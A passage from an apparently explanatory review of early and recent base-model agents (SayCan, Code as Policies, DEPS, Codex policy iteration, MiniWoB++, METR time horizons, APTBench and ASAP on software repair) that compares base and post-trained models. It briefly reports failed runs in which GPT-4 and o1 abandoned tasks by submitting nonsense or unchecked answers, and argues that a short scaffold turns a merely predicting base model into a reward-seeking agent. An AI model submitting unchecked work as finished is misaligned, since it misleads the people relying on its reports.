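With PaLM instead of FLAN, planning errors fell from 30% to 16% and execution errors from 39% to 26%. Ahn and colleagues say that PaLM halved the errors, which is about right for planning, but execution errors fell only by a third. On 101 instructions, the planning gap is probably too large to be chance, while the execution gap is borderline.

PaLM and FLAN differ in size and pretraining data as well as instruction tuning, and Ahn and colleagues developed their prompt on PaLM, so PaLM's lead doesn't show that tuning made FLAN worse. They suggest that PaLM's broader and better pretraining data may explain the lead.

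In another test, each model wrote its plan freely and a program matched every step to the most similar skill, without using any estimates of success. PaLM-540B planned 74% of instructions correctly, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM 72%, and FLAN 43%. The smaller PaLM is less than half FLAN's size, so size can't explain FLAN's lower score. The smaller PaLM also nearly matched PaLM-540B here, although it had done poorly with ReAct. Putting a few kitchen skills in order seems to require a much less capable model than researching a question on Wikipedia does.

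SayCan's ranking then raised PaLM-540B by 10 points, to 84%, and FLAN by 27, to 70%. On long tasks, FLAN planned none correctly when writing freely and 47% correctly with SayCan. The surrounding program made up for much of what the weaker model lacked, so SayCan's headline figures reflect the language model's ability less than they seem to. Restricting the choice to a list did not help by itself, at least for PaLM. Ranking the list by PaLM's probabilities alone gave 67%, slightly below the 74% for free writing. Scoring helps because it produces numbers that the program can combine with what the robot's sensors show.

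### Programs as actions

SayCan can only use the skills on its list, so the robot can't move a can slightly to the right if the list has no skill for that. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a base model much more freedom in *Code as Policies* by having it write the robot's instructions in Python. They used code-davinci-002 and always took its most probable next token.

The prompt starts with lines that import the available functions, such as one that finds an object in the camera image and one that puts an object at a given position. Several examples follow, each with a command written as a comment and a few lines of code that carry it out. The scaffold adds the user's new command as another comment, and the most likely continuation is code that carries it out. This invented example shows such a completion.

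```python
# slide the green cup left, 2 cm at a time, until it is next to the plate.
while distance('green cup', 'plate') > 0.01:
    move('green cup', left=0.02)
```

The format suits code-davinci-002 because files full of commented functions are common in its pretraining data. The model also filled in numbers that nobody had specified, such as doubling the speed when a user told the robot to repeat a movement "but faster".

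Before running a program, the scaffold checks that it contains no import statements, no variables with names reserved for Python's internals, and no calls that would execute further code from a string. Liang and colleagues call this a check that the program is safe to run. It protects the computer, but it doesn't check where the arm will go or how fast it will move. Any physical safety must have come from the functions that the prompt made available.

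If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, the scaffold has the model write that function too, and repeats this for any missing functions inside it. This raised code-davinci-002's pass rate from 81% to 95% on 37 robot-themed programming problems, and from 45.7% to 53.0% on HumanEval, a general set of short programming problems. The robot results also include a 175-billion-parameter "GPT-3", which scored 68% without this method and 84% with it, but a footnote identifies it as InstructGPT, a tuned model.

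Liang and colleagues tested their system on the robot's tasks in a simulation with ten coloured blocks and ten bowls, running 50 trials per task. They compared it with a language model that planned in ordinary sentences and with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. Their prompt had one example for each of the familiar tasks. Success rates are in per cent.

| Tasks | CLIPort | Plans in sentences | Programs |
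|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, all familiar | 78.8 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| Several steps, new objects or places | 36.8 | 88.0 | 97.6 |
| Several steps, new instructions as well | 0.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Precise positions, all familiar | 97.3 | not applicable | 89.3 |
| Precise positions, new objects or places | 0.0 | not applicable | 73.3 |
| Precise positions, new instructions as well | 0.0 | not applicable | 62.0 |

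New instructions lowered the success rate from 97.6% to 80% on tasks with several steps. Bhambri and colleagues saw a much larger drop in ALFWorld when neither example matched the task. The difference may be partly because the new instructions here still involved arranging blocks and bowls with the same few functions. Liang and colleagues expected trouble with anything much longer or more abstract than the examples, such as building a house out of the blocks. They also demonstrated the system on real robots, including one in a kitchen, but reported no success rates for them.

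Unlike in SayCan, the model translates the command into a program, including the stopping condition, and Python then runs it. In the cup example, the robot can't stop early or lose track of the plate, because the program checks the distance on every pass through the loop. But if the model has written the wrong condition, Python will execute that just as reliably. The model can't detect the mistake while the program runs, because the observations go to the program and not into the model's context. A program can call the model again, for instance to work out which block is now furthest to the left, but only where the code contains such a call.

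Later systems kept the format and added more supervision. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits Code as Policies with giving clear form to the idea of using generated Python to control a robot. The survey's list of successors includes Code-BT, which turns generated programs into controllers with constrained execution, and ALRM, which combines code generation with monitoring in a continuing loop. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still calls physical grounding the main bottleneck, because code is discrete and symbolic while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random.

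### Replanning in Minecraft

Minecraft tasks take longer and depend on strict recipes. To mine a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires smelted iron, which requires a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and so on back to wood. In *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) built an agent called DEPS, in which a language model writes a plan for such a task as code-like steps and lists the materials and tools each step requires.

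A neural network separate from the language model, trained on recordings of play, moves the character and carries out the plan one step at a time. A program checks the inventory to see whether each step succeeded. If a step failed, the program describes the inventory in text, a language model explains what went wrong, and the planner writes a new plan with the failure and the explanation in its context. Where the plan allows a choice, such as which kind of tree to cut, another trained network picks the option it predicts will be quickest.

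DEPS is only partly a base-model agent. In Minecraft, the planner was code-davinci-002, but the explainer was text-davinci-003, a tuned model. The DEPS experiments in ALFWorld and on a simulated tabletop used text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT as planners, so their results aren't evidence about base models. Wang and colleagues call their planner "zero-shot", meaning that they didn't train it, but its prompt contained worked examples.

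They ran each Minecraft task 30 times. The character started with nothing, and the time limit ranged from 2.5 to 10 minutes. They count 71 tasks, but the groups they list add up to 69. For comparison, they had code-davinci-002 write one plan with no second attempt, and they also tested a version of Code as Policies adapted to the game, using the same model. The last column comes from a text-only version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and needs no network to move the character. Success rates are in per cent.

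| Tasks | Kinds of step needed | Single plan | Code as Policies | DEPS | DEPS, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wooden items | 2–5 | 28.6 | 60.1 | 79.8 | 100 |
| Simple tools | 3–7 | 37.1 | 60.1 | 79.5 | 90 |
| Hunting and food | 5–9 | 15.1 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 80 |
| Digging | 7–9 | 15.9 | 20.3 | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| Armour and equipment | 5–11 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 29.2 | 64.7 |
| Iron tools | 11 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 57.1 |
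| Other iron items | 11–14 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 69.6 |
| Diamond | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 50 |

Success falls steeply as the number of steps grows. DEPS failed at least 86% of the time in the three hardest groups of tasks, although Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that it can "robustly" accomplish more than 70 tasks. Much of this failure came from the network that moved the character, which collected a single oak log in only 39% of attempts. With a perfect controller in its place, DEPS got a diamond in 60% of runs instead of 0.6%. The plans also got worse, though more slowly. In the text-only game, where movements can't fail, the success rate was 100% on basic items and between 50% and 70% on tasks that needed iron.

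Replanning raised the success rate on basic items from 28.6% with one plan to 50.6% with one revision allowed and 79.8% with five. The hardest tasks needed more revisions. For iron tools, five gave a success rate of only 1.9%, and the 13.8% in the table required as many as would fit into the model's context, about seven or eight. These gains can't all be attributed to the base model, because the tuned explainer diagnosed the failures.

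The persistence also came from the program, which detected each failure and restarted the planner until the task succeeded, time ran out or the context was full. Each time, code-davinci-002 could only write another plan. It helped keep to the goal by recalling the recipes and ordering the steps so that each one supplied what the next required.

Wang and colleagues also tried different models as the planner and concluded that DEPS made their success rates "almost identical". The rates were fairly close on the easier groups, but on iron items other than tools, code-davinci-002 reached 12.6%, "GPT-3" 5.3%, ChatGPT 5.2% and GPT-4 16.4%. The "GPT-3" was probably text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3 when describing their ALFWorld experiments. Code-davinci-002, a base model, may have beaten the tuned GPT-3 and ChatGPT because it could take longer inputs, which allowed more revisions.

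Knowledge of the game seems to have mattered at least as much. Wang and colleagues found that the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B, an open model, made a stone pickaxe in 50% of runs, compared with 73.3% for code-davinci-002. A Llama 2 model less than a fifth the size reached 80% after they trained it further on Minecraft text from the internet.

### Learning a game from past attempts

SayCan, Code as Policies and DEPS all started from examples written by people who knew how to do the task. Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, used no such examples. Their agent begins by acting more or less at random, and a program saves everything that happens. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent can improve only through prompts that draw on this growing record of its own attempts.

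To choose a move, the program has the model imagine the consequences of each possible action. It fills a prompt with past moments in which the agent took that action, written as lines of Python, and the model predicts the reward, whether the game ends, and the next state. A further prompt with stretches of recent games leads the model to predict the agent's next action. The program repeats this until the model predicts the end of the game, and then adds up the predicted rewards:

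$$\hat{Q}(o_t, a) = \sum_{k=1}^{u} \gamma^{k-1} r^{(k)}, \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(o_t, a).$$

Here $o_t$ is the current state of the game, $r^{(k)}$ is the reward that the model predicts at imagined step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the simplest game, called "chain", the agent stands on one of eight squares numbered 0 to 7. It can move left, move right or "try goal", which ends the game and earns a reward of 1 only on square 4. Suppose it is on square 2, $\gamma$ is 0.8, and the model has seen enough games to predict well. If the imagined game starts with a move right, the reward comes at the third step and is worth $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Moving left first adds two steps, so the reward is worth $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. Trying the goal immediately earns nothing. The program therefore moves right.

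The agent's better moves then go into the record, so later prompts contain better play. This improves the imagined games and the estimates used to choose the next move. In reinforcement learning, this cycle is called policy iteration, and it normally updates a table or a network's weights. In a small version of Space Invaders, the agent first learned to shoot down one of two aliens and later both.

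Brooks and colleagues tested it on six games, with four repetitions each. The games were "chain", a version of chain with a distracting extra number, a nine-square maze, a ball-catching game, Space Invaders, and a task of bringing a moving point to rest near the middle of a line. Only the largest Codex model learned consistently across all six. Brooks and colleagues call this model code-davinci-001 in the paper's introduction and code-davinci-002 in its experiments section.

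None of the four other models learned anything beyond "chain". They were GPT-J (6 billion parameters), InCoder (6.7 billion), OPT-30B (30 billion), and code-cushman-001, a smaller Codex model. In several cases they failed to infer the logic of successful games from the prompt, so the players they simulated made poor moves. Brooks and colleagues think size played a part but note that the models had different training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. Training on code was clearly not enough, since InCoder and code-cushman-001 had both been trained on plenty of it.

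The model's predictions depended a good deal on the scaffold. Most moments in a game don't end it, so a random sample from the record could easily lead the model to predict that games never end. The program therefore duplicated the rarer cases until endings and non-endings were equally common, and did the same for rewards. In the harder games, the model's predictions were unreliable until the researchers added hints to the text, such as whether the ball was to the left or right of the paddle. Removing the hints or the balancing worsened performance in at least one game.

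The paper's first version claimed that Codex had "no prior knowledge" of the games. In the version published in 2023, Brooks and colleagues say only that Codex wasn't trained to perform the tasks. The later claim is safer because public code contains many small mazes and catching games, and familiarity with them may have helped.

The model predicted what would happen next in a log of somebody playing, and no prompt instructed it to win. One line of the program picked the action with the highest total reward. Brooks and colleagues tested a version without that line, in which the model imitated successful past play, and it did not learn to play well in all six games. The program therefore did almost all of the work of pursuing the goal, by storing the rewards, comparing the options and choosing the action.

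This is a problem for the proposal to keep base models as forecasters and advisers on the grounds that they only predict. The model in this system also only predicts, but a short program turns its predictions into an agent that seeks reward. The games were tiny because Codex couldn't reliably predict more complicated ones, and Brooks and colleagues expected that the method would work on harder games with better models.

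## Early comparisons of base and post-trained models on the same tasks

Most of the agents described so far ran on base models, but within two years researchers had largely stopped testing base models as agents. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 29 models on eight kinds of agent task. Nearly all were post-trained, and even the open Llama 2 models were the chat versions.

Two studies from this period gave the same multi-step tasks to an early OpenAI base model and to later tuned models. The base model scored at or near zero in both, which was reason enough for people building agents to switch to tuned models. But it is hard to tell from these studies how much of the difference came from post-training.

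### Browser tasks with davinci and its successors

MiniWoB++ is a set of small simulated web pages, each with a written instruction, such as ticking certain checkboxes or forwarding an email. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, built an agent that receives the page's HTML and can click, move the mouse, type text and press keys. It must write each action to match one of five fixed patterns.

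The method has the model criticise and revise its own output. In one example, the agent has to use a terminal to delete a file whose name ends in ".rb". The model writes a plan, then the scaffold prompts it to find problems with the plan and write a better one. For each step of the new plan, the scaffold supplies the start of a sentence, "Based on the current plan and task, the next proper instruction should be", and the model completes it with an action. The scaffold then uses another unfinished sentence to get the model to adjust the action to what is on the page. If the result matches none of the five patterns, the scaffold prompts for a corrected version up to three times, and the run fails if none of the corrections match.

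The prompt also held a few demonstrations of each task. In the conference version of *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim and colleagues report that the agent, using the tuned models gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, beat the best agents trained on human demonstrations by 37 percentage points across 55 tasks.

Kim and colleagues then compared three models on nine of the tasks: davinci, the original GPT-3; text-davinci-002, which had only supervised tuning; and gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had trained on instructions and human preferences. Gpt-3.5-turbo solved the three easy tasks 96% to 98% of the time, the three medium ones 62% to 74% and the three hard ones 20% to 56%. (The 56% is for clicking through tabs, but their full results give 76% for that task.) They show the comparison only as a chart, in which davinci appears to score zero at all three levels of difficulty. They conclude that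 language models struggle with these tasks without instruction tuning.

They also give a reason to doubt that conclusion. They observed that davinci understood HTML and the patterns fairly well and could reason about them, so they suspected that it lacked a sufficiently elaborate prompt. The unfinished sentences in their prompt are close to ideal for a base model, because the likely continuation is the wanted action, but the critique is a request, which suits a base model badly. In ReAct, where the prompt showed complete runs, a tuned GPT-3 scored higher than PaLM-540B on HotpotQA and ALFWorld but lower on FEVER and WebShop.

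Even the tuned model, gpt-3.5-turbo, relied heavily on the format check. When Kim and colleagues removed the check, the model's success rate on the easy tasks fell by 60%. So it often wrote actions that the scaffold couldn't run, then fixed them when prompted. A model that made the same mistakes but couldn't use the correction would have failed most of these runs, however well it understood the page.

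Self-criticism was less dependable. Kim and colleagues also tried it on arithmetic and common-sense questions, where it seemed to help, but only because a program stopped the revisions once the answer matched the answer key. Without that check, gpt-3.5-turbo found faults in correct answers, and its score fell from 78% to 73% on a set of school maths problems and from 65% to 46% on one set of common-sense questions. So we can't explain davinci's failure by saying that the tuned models could reliably spot their own mistakes and davinci couldn't.

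### METR's zero for davinci-002

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, ran a broader comparison. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks and then gave the tasks to models, with about eight runs per task. For each model they fitted the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

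where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $h$ and $\beta$ are chosen to fit the model's results. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Kwa and colleagues call it the 50% time horizon.

The tasks came from three sets. HCAST has 97 tasks in software, machine learning and security that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. SWAA has 66 single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote SWAA because the other tasks were too hard for the older models. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

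| Model | Kind | SWAA (single step) | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | base | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | post-trained | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | post-trained | 98 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | post-trained | 97 | 30 | 2 |
| o1 | post-trained | 100 | 54 | 7 |

On HCAST and RE-Bench, every model here except o1 used the same simple scaffold, which lets the model run one Python or Bash command at a time and returns the output. Davinci-002 never completed a task in that scaffold.

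METR nevertheless gives davinci-002 a time horizon of a few seconds, based entirely on the single-step questions. In one, the model must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and "credentials.txt" is among the options. It answers without using a tool or receiving an observation. Some of the questions are multiple choice, with a 25% chance of guessing right, and the fitted curve doesn't correct for guessing. Kwa and colleagues note that this affects only the horizons of the two oldest models. The few seconds are therefore a rough measure of what davinci-002 knows about software work, not of how long it could act as an agent. The study's only evidence on the latter is its score of zero.

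The most capable model in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. METR has revised its task set since the original study, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the revisions couldn't explain a gap between seconds and 16 hours.

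Kwa and colleagues print a run that shows one way davinci-002 failed. The scaffold had found no command in the model's last output, so it added a message to that effect and repeated the required notation. Davinci-002 then wrote five lines in the style of a terminal session, to create a file, start Python, wait ten seconds, quit and submit a program. None of the lines used the notation. The reminder was formatted as a user message, which a base model hasn't learned to treat as addressed to itself.

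Davinci-002 did score on the single-step questions, which came with a few-shot prompt. For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues used a general scaffold with no task-specific prompting. They spent two to three weeks of engineering on getting good performance from o1 and the same on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. They say that such work can make a very large difference and that their results are a reasonable lower bound. The bound may be especially loose for a base model, because nobody seems to have written a transcript for it to imitate.

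Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in the second row of the table, is a tuned model that answered 95% of the single-step questions correctly, yet it completed only 1% of HCAST. GPT-4 reached 23% in the same scaffold, so the large improvement came between two tuned models. Liu and colleagues found a similar spread in AgentBench, where an overall score of 1 is roughly average for a model. GPT-4 scored 4.01, while two tuned open models of 12 billion parameters, dolly-12b and oasst-12b, scored 0.14 and 0.03. Post-training made a model easier to put into a general scaffold, but it didn't make every model a competent agent.

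METR's study also has no result for a base model as capable as code-davinci-002, which had written robot programs and planned in Minecraft. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues used davinci-002 in place of GPT-3, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a tuned model, in place of both code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002.

### Repeated failures after post-training

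PaLM-540B often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions on Wikipedia questions. Even early post-training might be expected to have stopped this, since human raters are unlikely to reward an agent for repeating a failed command. To find out how post-trained agents fail, Kwa and colleagues sampled unsuccessful runs from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and from o1, a later model trained to reason at length, and labeled each run by hand with one type of failure.

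| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

In over a third of the GPT-4 failures, the model repeated something that had already failed, such as a command that kept producing the same error. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 on instructions and human preferences, so this behavior persisted after the first rounds of post-training. In another run, a 2024 version of GPT-4 misplaced a backslash in a Python file and gave up after many attempts to fix the error. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar problem with duplicated and badly indented code, but after several failed edits it rewrote the whole file and got past the problem.

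The drop from 12 to 2 is too large to put down to chance, even with samples this small. Kwa and colleagues take it as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. That is probably true, but they also gave o1 a different scaffold because it seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. At each step, the new scaffold had the model write a plan, then three commands based on the plan and three not based on it. The model scored all six commands twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the best average. Generating alternatives to its plan gave o1 a way out of loops, and GPT-4's simpler scaffold did not provide one, so some of the improvement may be due to the scaffold.

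O1's most common failure was stopping too early, by submitting either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. This accounted for half of its failures and a quarter of GPT-4's. The comparison is less certain, because o1's failures were on harder tasks and the difference is small enough to be partly chance. SayCan's kitchen robot had a similar problem when it used PaLM-540B, although the likely cause there was a prompt full of short plans. Stopping at the right time seems to be difficult for models with and without post-training.

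### What else differed between the models

Davinci has 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI never published the sizes of the tuned models in either study, so nobody outside the company can correct the comparisons for size.

The models also had different context limits. Kim and colleagues give davinci's as 2,049 tokens, against about 4,100 for text-davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Their prompt had to hold the description of permitted actions, the demonstrations, the plan, the steps taken so far and the page's HTML. They dropped several tasks and shortened others because the HTML was too long for the models. On the remaining tasks, davinci had half the space of the other two models, and some of its runs may have ended because it ran out. Tuned models can run out of space too. In AgentBench, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were the only models whose runs ended for that reason. Liu and colleagues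 give both a limit of 2,048 tokens, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' figure for text-davinci-002.

Differences in pretraining data are probably a bigger problem for the browser comparison. MiniWoB++ presents its tasks as HTML, and text-davinci-002 was tuned from code-davinci-002, which had been trained heavily on code, while davinci had not. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2023, when they could still have compared text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002.

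Xu, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Lemur*, show how much further pretraining can change a base model. They continued pretraining Llama 2 70B on 90 billion tokens, with ten parts code to one part text. Without instruction tuning, the model's score on a set of data-science programming problems rose from 11.3% to 30.7%, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.9% to 64.5%.

They also tested three base models alongside their instruction-tuned versions on eight sets of questions about knowledge, reasoning and code. Each question needs only one answer, so these aren't agent tasks, but the pairs come much closer to holding pretraining fixed. The average scores are in per cent.

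| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 43.6 | 40.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| Lemur 70B | 47.9 | 55.0 |

Tuning raised one average, lowered another and left the third about the same. Post-training seems to have helped agent builders mainly by giving them a model that follows a written description of the tools and the notation, so they no longer had to write a transcript for each kind of task. If it had worked mainly by making models more knowledgeable or better at reasoning, all three averages should have improved. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute most badly formatted and invalid actions in AgentBench to poor instruction following.

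On that reading, much of davinci's and davinci-002's failure came from prompts written for tuned models, and a scaffold designed for text continuation should recover some of the lost performance. To measure how much, researchers would need to test the same model before and after post-training, with a prompt suited to each version. The open models of 2026 made this practical on real software tasks.

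## Open base models repairing software in 2026

In 2026, researchers gave six open base models 500 real software problems to fix, and the best models solved more than a third of them in an average run. A year earlier, in October 2025, much the same group had called testing base models on realistic agent tasks "not feasible" (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025, *APTBench*). The 2025 team, from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reasoned that models without post-training struggle with complex instructions and with tasks that take many turns, so they converted agents' transcripts into exam questions instead.

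### Exam questions made from transcripts

Developers want to know during pretraining whether a model will make a good agent, because changing course afterwards is expensive. The usual tests of base models predict this poorly. Qin and colleagues compared six models whose base versions all scored between 86% and 88% on a well-known test of general knowledge. After post-training, their scores differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent gets a project's code and a report of a problem, and has to edit the code so that the project's tests pass.

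APTBench uses successful runs by people and by agents, each cut off partway through. The model must then pick the next plan from a list or write the next command. Other questions test narrower skills, such as locating the faulty lines in a file. There are 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about research on the web. Most prompts begin with three solved questions. The prompts for choosing a plan end just after an opening bracket, so that the most likely next token is the letter of an option.

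That is a good way to get an answer out of a base model, but the questions can be arbitrary. In one example, the correct next plan is to rerun the script that reproduces the bug. The wrong options come from later in the same run, and one of them is to check whether the edits affect other tests, which an agent could do first and lose very little. The questions about commands require an exact match, so a different command with the same effect counts as wrong.

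The 14 base models tested averaged between 23% and 53% on the software questions. None wrote the right next command in a bug-fixing run more than about 30% of the time. When picking the faulty lines from four options, they scored between 22% and 34%, where guessing would give 25%.

Qin and colleagues report a strong correlation between a base model's APTBench score and its post-trained version's score on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was stronger when they left out the questions with the longest contexts, and they suspect that some models handle long inputs badly. The omitted questions include those most like an agent's actual work, which ask for the next plan or the next command in a bug-fixing run. GLM-4.5 scored exactly zero on the next command in bug fixing but 43% on the next command when installing software, which looks more like a problem with the input or formatting than an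 inability to write commands.

APTBench also can't show how a model copes with its own mistakes, since every question about an agent's next step continues a successful run.

### Taking over another agent's run

In 2026, Qin and colleagues let the models act as agents, using a method called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). ASAP leaves the model's weights unchanged and modifies existing scaffolds, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, two open-source programs for running coding agents. Its three parts are a log format, a borrowed opening and a few hints.

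The format mixes Markdown with XML tags. Each step begins with a Markdown heading for the model's thought. The command goes between "bash" tags, and the scaffold adds the output between "observation" tags. Generation starts from the heading and stops at the tag that closes the command. Qin and colleagues chose this format because pretraining data contains a lot of text that looks roughly like it.

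The opening is the first three steps that a post-trained model took on the same task. Qin and colleagues took these steps from runs by Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, and gave every base model the same three for a given task. The steps might list the project's files or open a few that look relevant. They checked that the steps didn't reveal the solution, and stopped at three because some longer openings contained parts of the correct fix.

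The hints deal with two ways base models got stuck. Some models submitted their work before changing anything. The scaffold rejects the first such submission and adds a line saying that at least one source file should be edited. If the model submits nothing again, the scaffold accepts the empty patch (a patch is the set of edits a run produces) and the run ends. When a model repeats an action without making progress, the scaffold drops the repetition and suggests a different approach, and it ends the run if the model does it again. Every run also has a limit of 30 steps.

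PaLM-540B got into loops like these on Wikipedia questions, and the ReAct scaffold did nothing to stop them. ASAP's scaffold helps the model a little in keeping to the goal by reminding it once that the task is to change some code. Qin and colleagues don't report how much the scores depend on these hints.

### How pure the base models are

The six models come from four developers. MiMo-V2.5-Base, from Xiaomi, has 310 billion parameters but uses 15 billion of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The others are a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the older Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GLM-4.5-Base and Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base.

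It is less clear than with PaLM that these models were only pretrained. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind three of them, describes the 35-billion-parameter model as "pre-trained only" and intends it for fine-tuning and experiments rather than direct use. But Qwen says of the 9-billion-parameter version that it trained the special tokens that mark the start and end of a chat turn, to make later fine-tuning more efficient. So that model has probably seen some text in chat format.

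MiMo's base version may also have had more than pretraining. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*, the published description of the model, lists fine-tuning on agentic data and reinforcement learning as stages after pretraining. It reports that the context window grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens during fine-tuning, yet the base version already has a window of 256,000. Xiaomi may have extended the base version separately. Developers can also put transcripts of agents into the pretraining data, in which case a base model has already been trained on many examples of agents at work.

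### What they could repair

Qin and colleagues ran each model eight times on all 500 tasks with each of the two scaffolds.

| Model | SWE-agent: pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Solved in all 8 runs | OpenHands: pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Solved in all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 37.70 | 59.40 | 82 | 37.52 | 60.80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 34.23 | 56.20 | 67 | 39.23 | 61.80 | 69 |
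| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 21.85 | 46.60 | 16 | 32.95 | 55.40 | 51 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 15.97 | 41.40 | 4 | 19.73 | 44.80 | 11 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 7.38 | 24.20 | 0 | 4.00 | 14.40 | 0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base | 7.12 | 23.00 | 0 | 4.67 | 18.20 | 0 |

With SWE-agent, MiMo solved 82 of the 500 tasks in every run, 215 in only some runs, and 203 in none. A user who needs the first attempt to work could rely on MiMo for at most those 82, and wouldn't know in advance which ones they are.

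Size explains little of the ranking. GLM-4.5-Base, with 355 billion parameters, did worse than a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion. Qwen3.5-35B is one generation newer than Qwen3-30B and about the same size, but its pass@1 is more than four times as high with SWE-agent and almost ten times as high with OpenHands. The difference between these two models is mostly in their training.

The exam questions and the actual runs also rank one pair of models differently. In *APTBench*, Qwen3-30B averaged slightly higher than GLM-4.5 on the software questions, at 41.6% against 40.3%. As an agent, GLM-4.5 solved about twice as many tasks as Qwen3-30B in an average run with SWE-agent, and five times as many with OpenHands. GLM-4.5's average was so low because it scored zero on one type of question, but a developer relying on that average would have preferred the weaker agent.

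The scaffold made a large difference to some models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 points higher with OpenHands than with SWE-agent, and the number of tasks it solved in every run rose from 16 to 51. Qwen3-30B's score fell by nearly half with the same change. The six models ranked almost the same with both scaffolds, but MiMo and Qwen3.5-35B swapped places at the top, so these results don't show which of the two is the better agent.

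The scores of post-trained models also depend on the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives results for three open models, each with three scaffolds, on a separate set of 642 software tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. These gaps are mostly smaller than those for base models, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, which left little room for a gap.

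Qin and colleagues also tested the six models on two other kinds of work. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus has 830 research questions that the agent answers by searching a collection of documents.

| Benchmark | Lowest pass@1 (%) | Highest pass@1 (%) | Most tasks solved in all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.50 (Gemma4-26B) | 26.69 (Qwen3.5-35B) | 11 of 89 (Qwen3.5-35B) |
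| BrowseComp-Plus | 14.64 (Gemma4-26B) | 29.44 (MiMo-V2.5) | 125 of 830 (MiMo-V2.5) |

The weak models fell less far behind on the terminal tasks and research questions than on software repair. The best pass@1 was about twice the worst on these two benchmarks, compared with about five times the worst on software repair with SWE-agent. Qwen3-30B, which did not repair any bug in all eight runs, solved five of the terminal tasks and 29 of the research questions in every run. Some terminal tasks may be short and easy. The borrowed opening could also help more in a short task than in a long one, but Qin and colleagues tested its effect only on software repair.

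### How much came from the prompt

They ran that test and a test of the format on 100 of the 500 tasks, with three runs each. The scores are percentages.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-35B: pass@1 | pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5: pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Markdown and XML, three opening steps) | 33.00 | 50.00 | 42.00 | 59.00 |
| XML only | 27.00 | 38.00 | 38.00 | 52.00 |
| Markdown only | 21.67 | 35.00 | 30.67 | 47.00 |
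| JSON only | 4.33 | 13.00 | 14.67 | 30.00 |
| One opening step | 27.67 | 43.00 | 32.00 | 53.00 |
| No opening steps | 24.00 | 41.00 | 28.00 | 46.00 |

With only 100 tasks, each pass@1 score could be off by roughly eight points. Differences within a column are more reliable because every prompt was tested on the same tasks, but the gap between the mixed format and pure XML could still be partly due to chance, especially since Qin and colleagues picked the mixed format because it scored highest.

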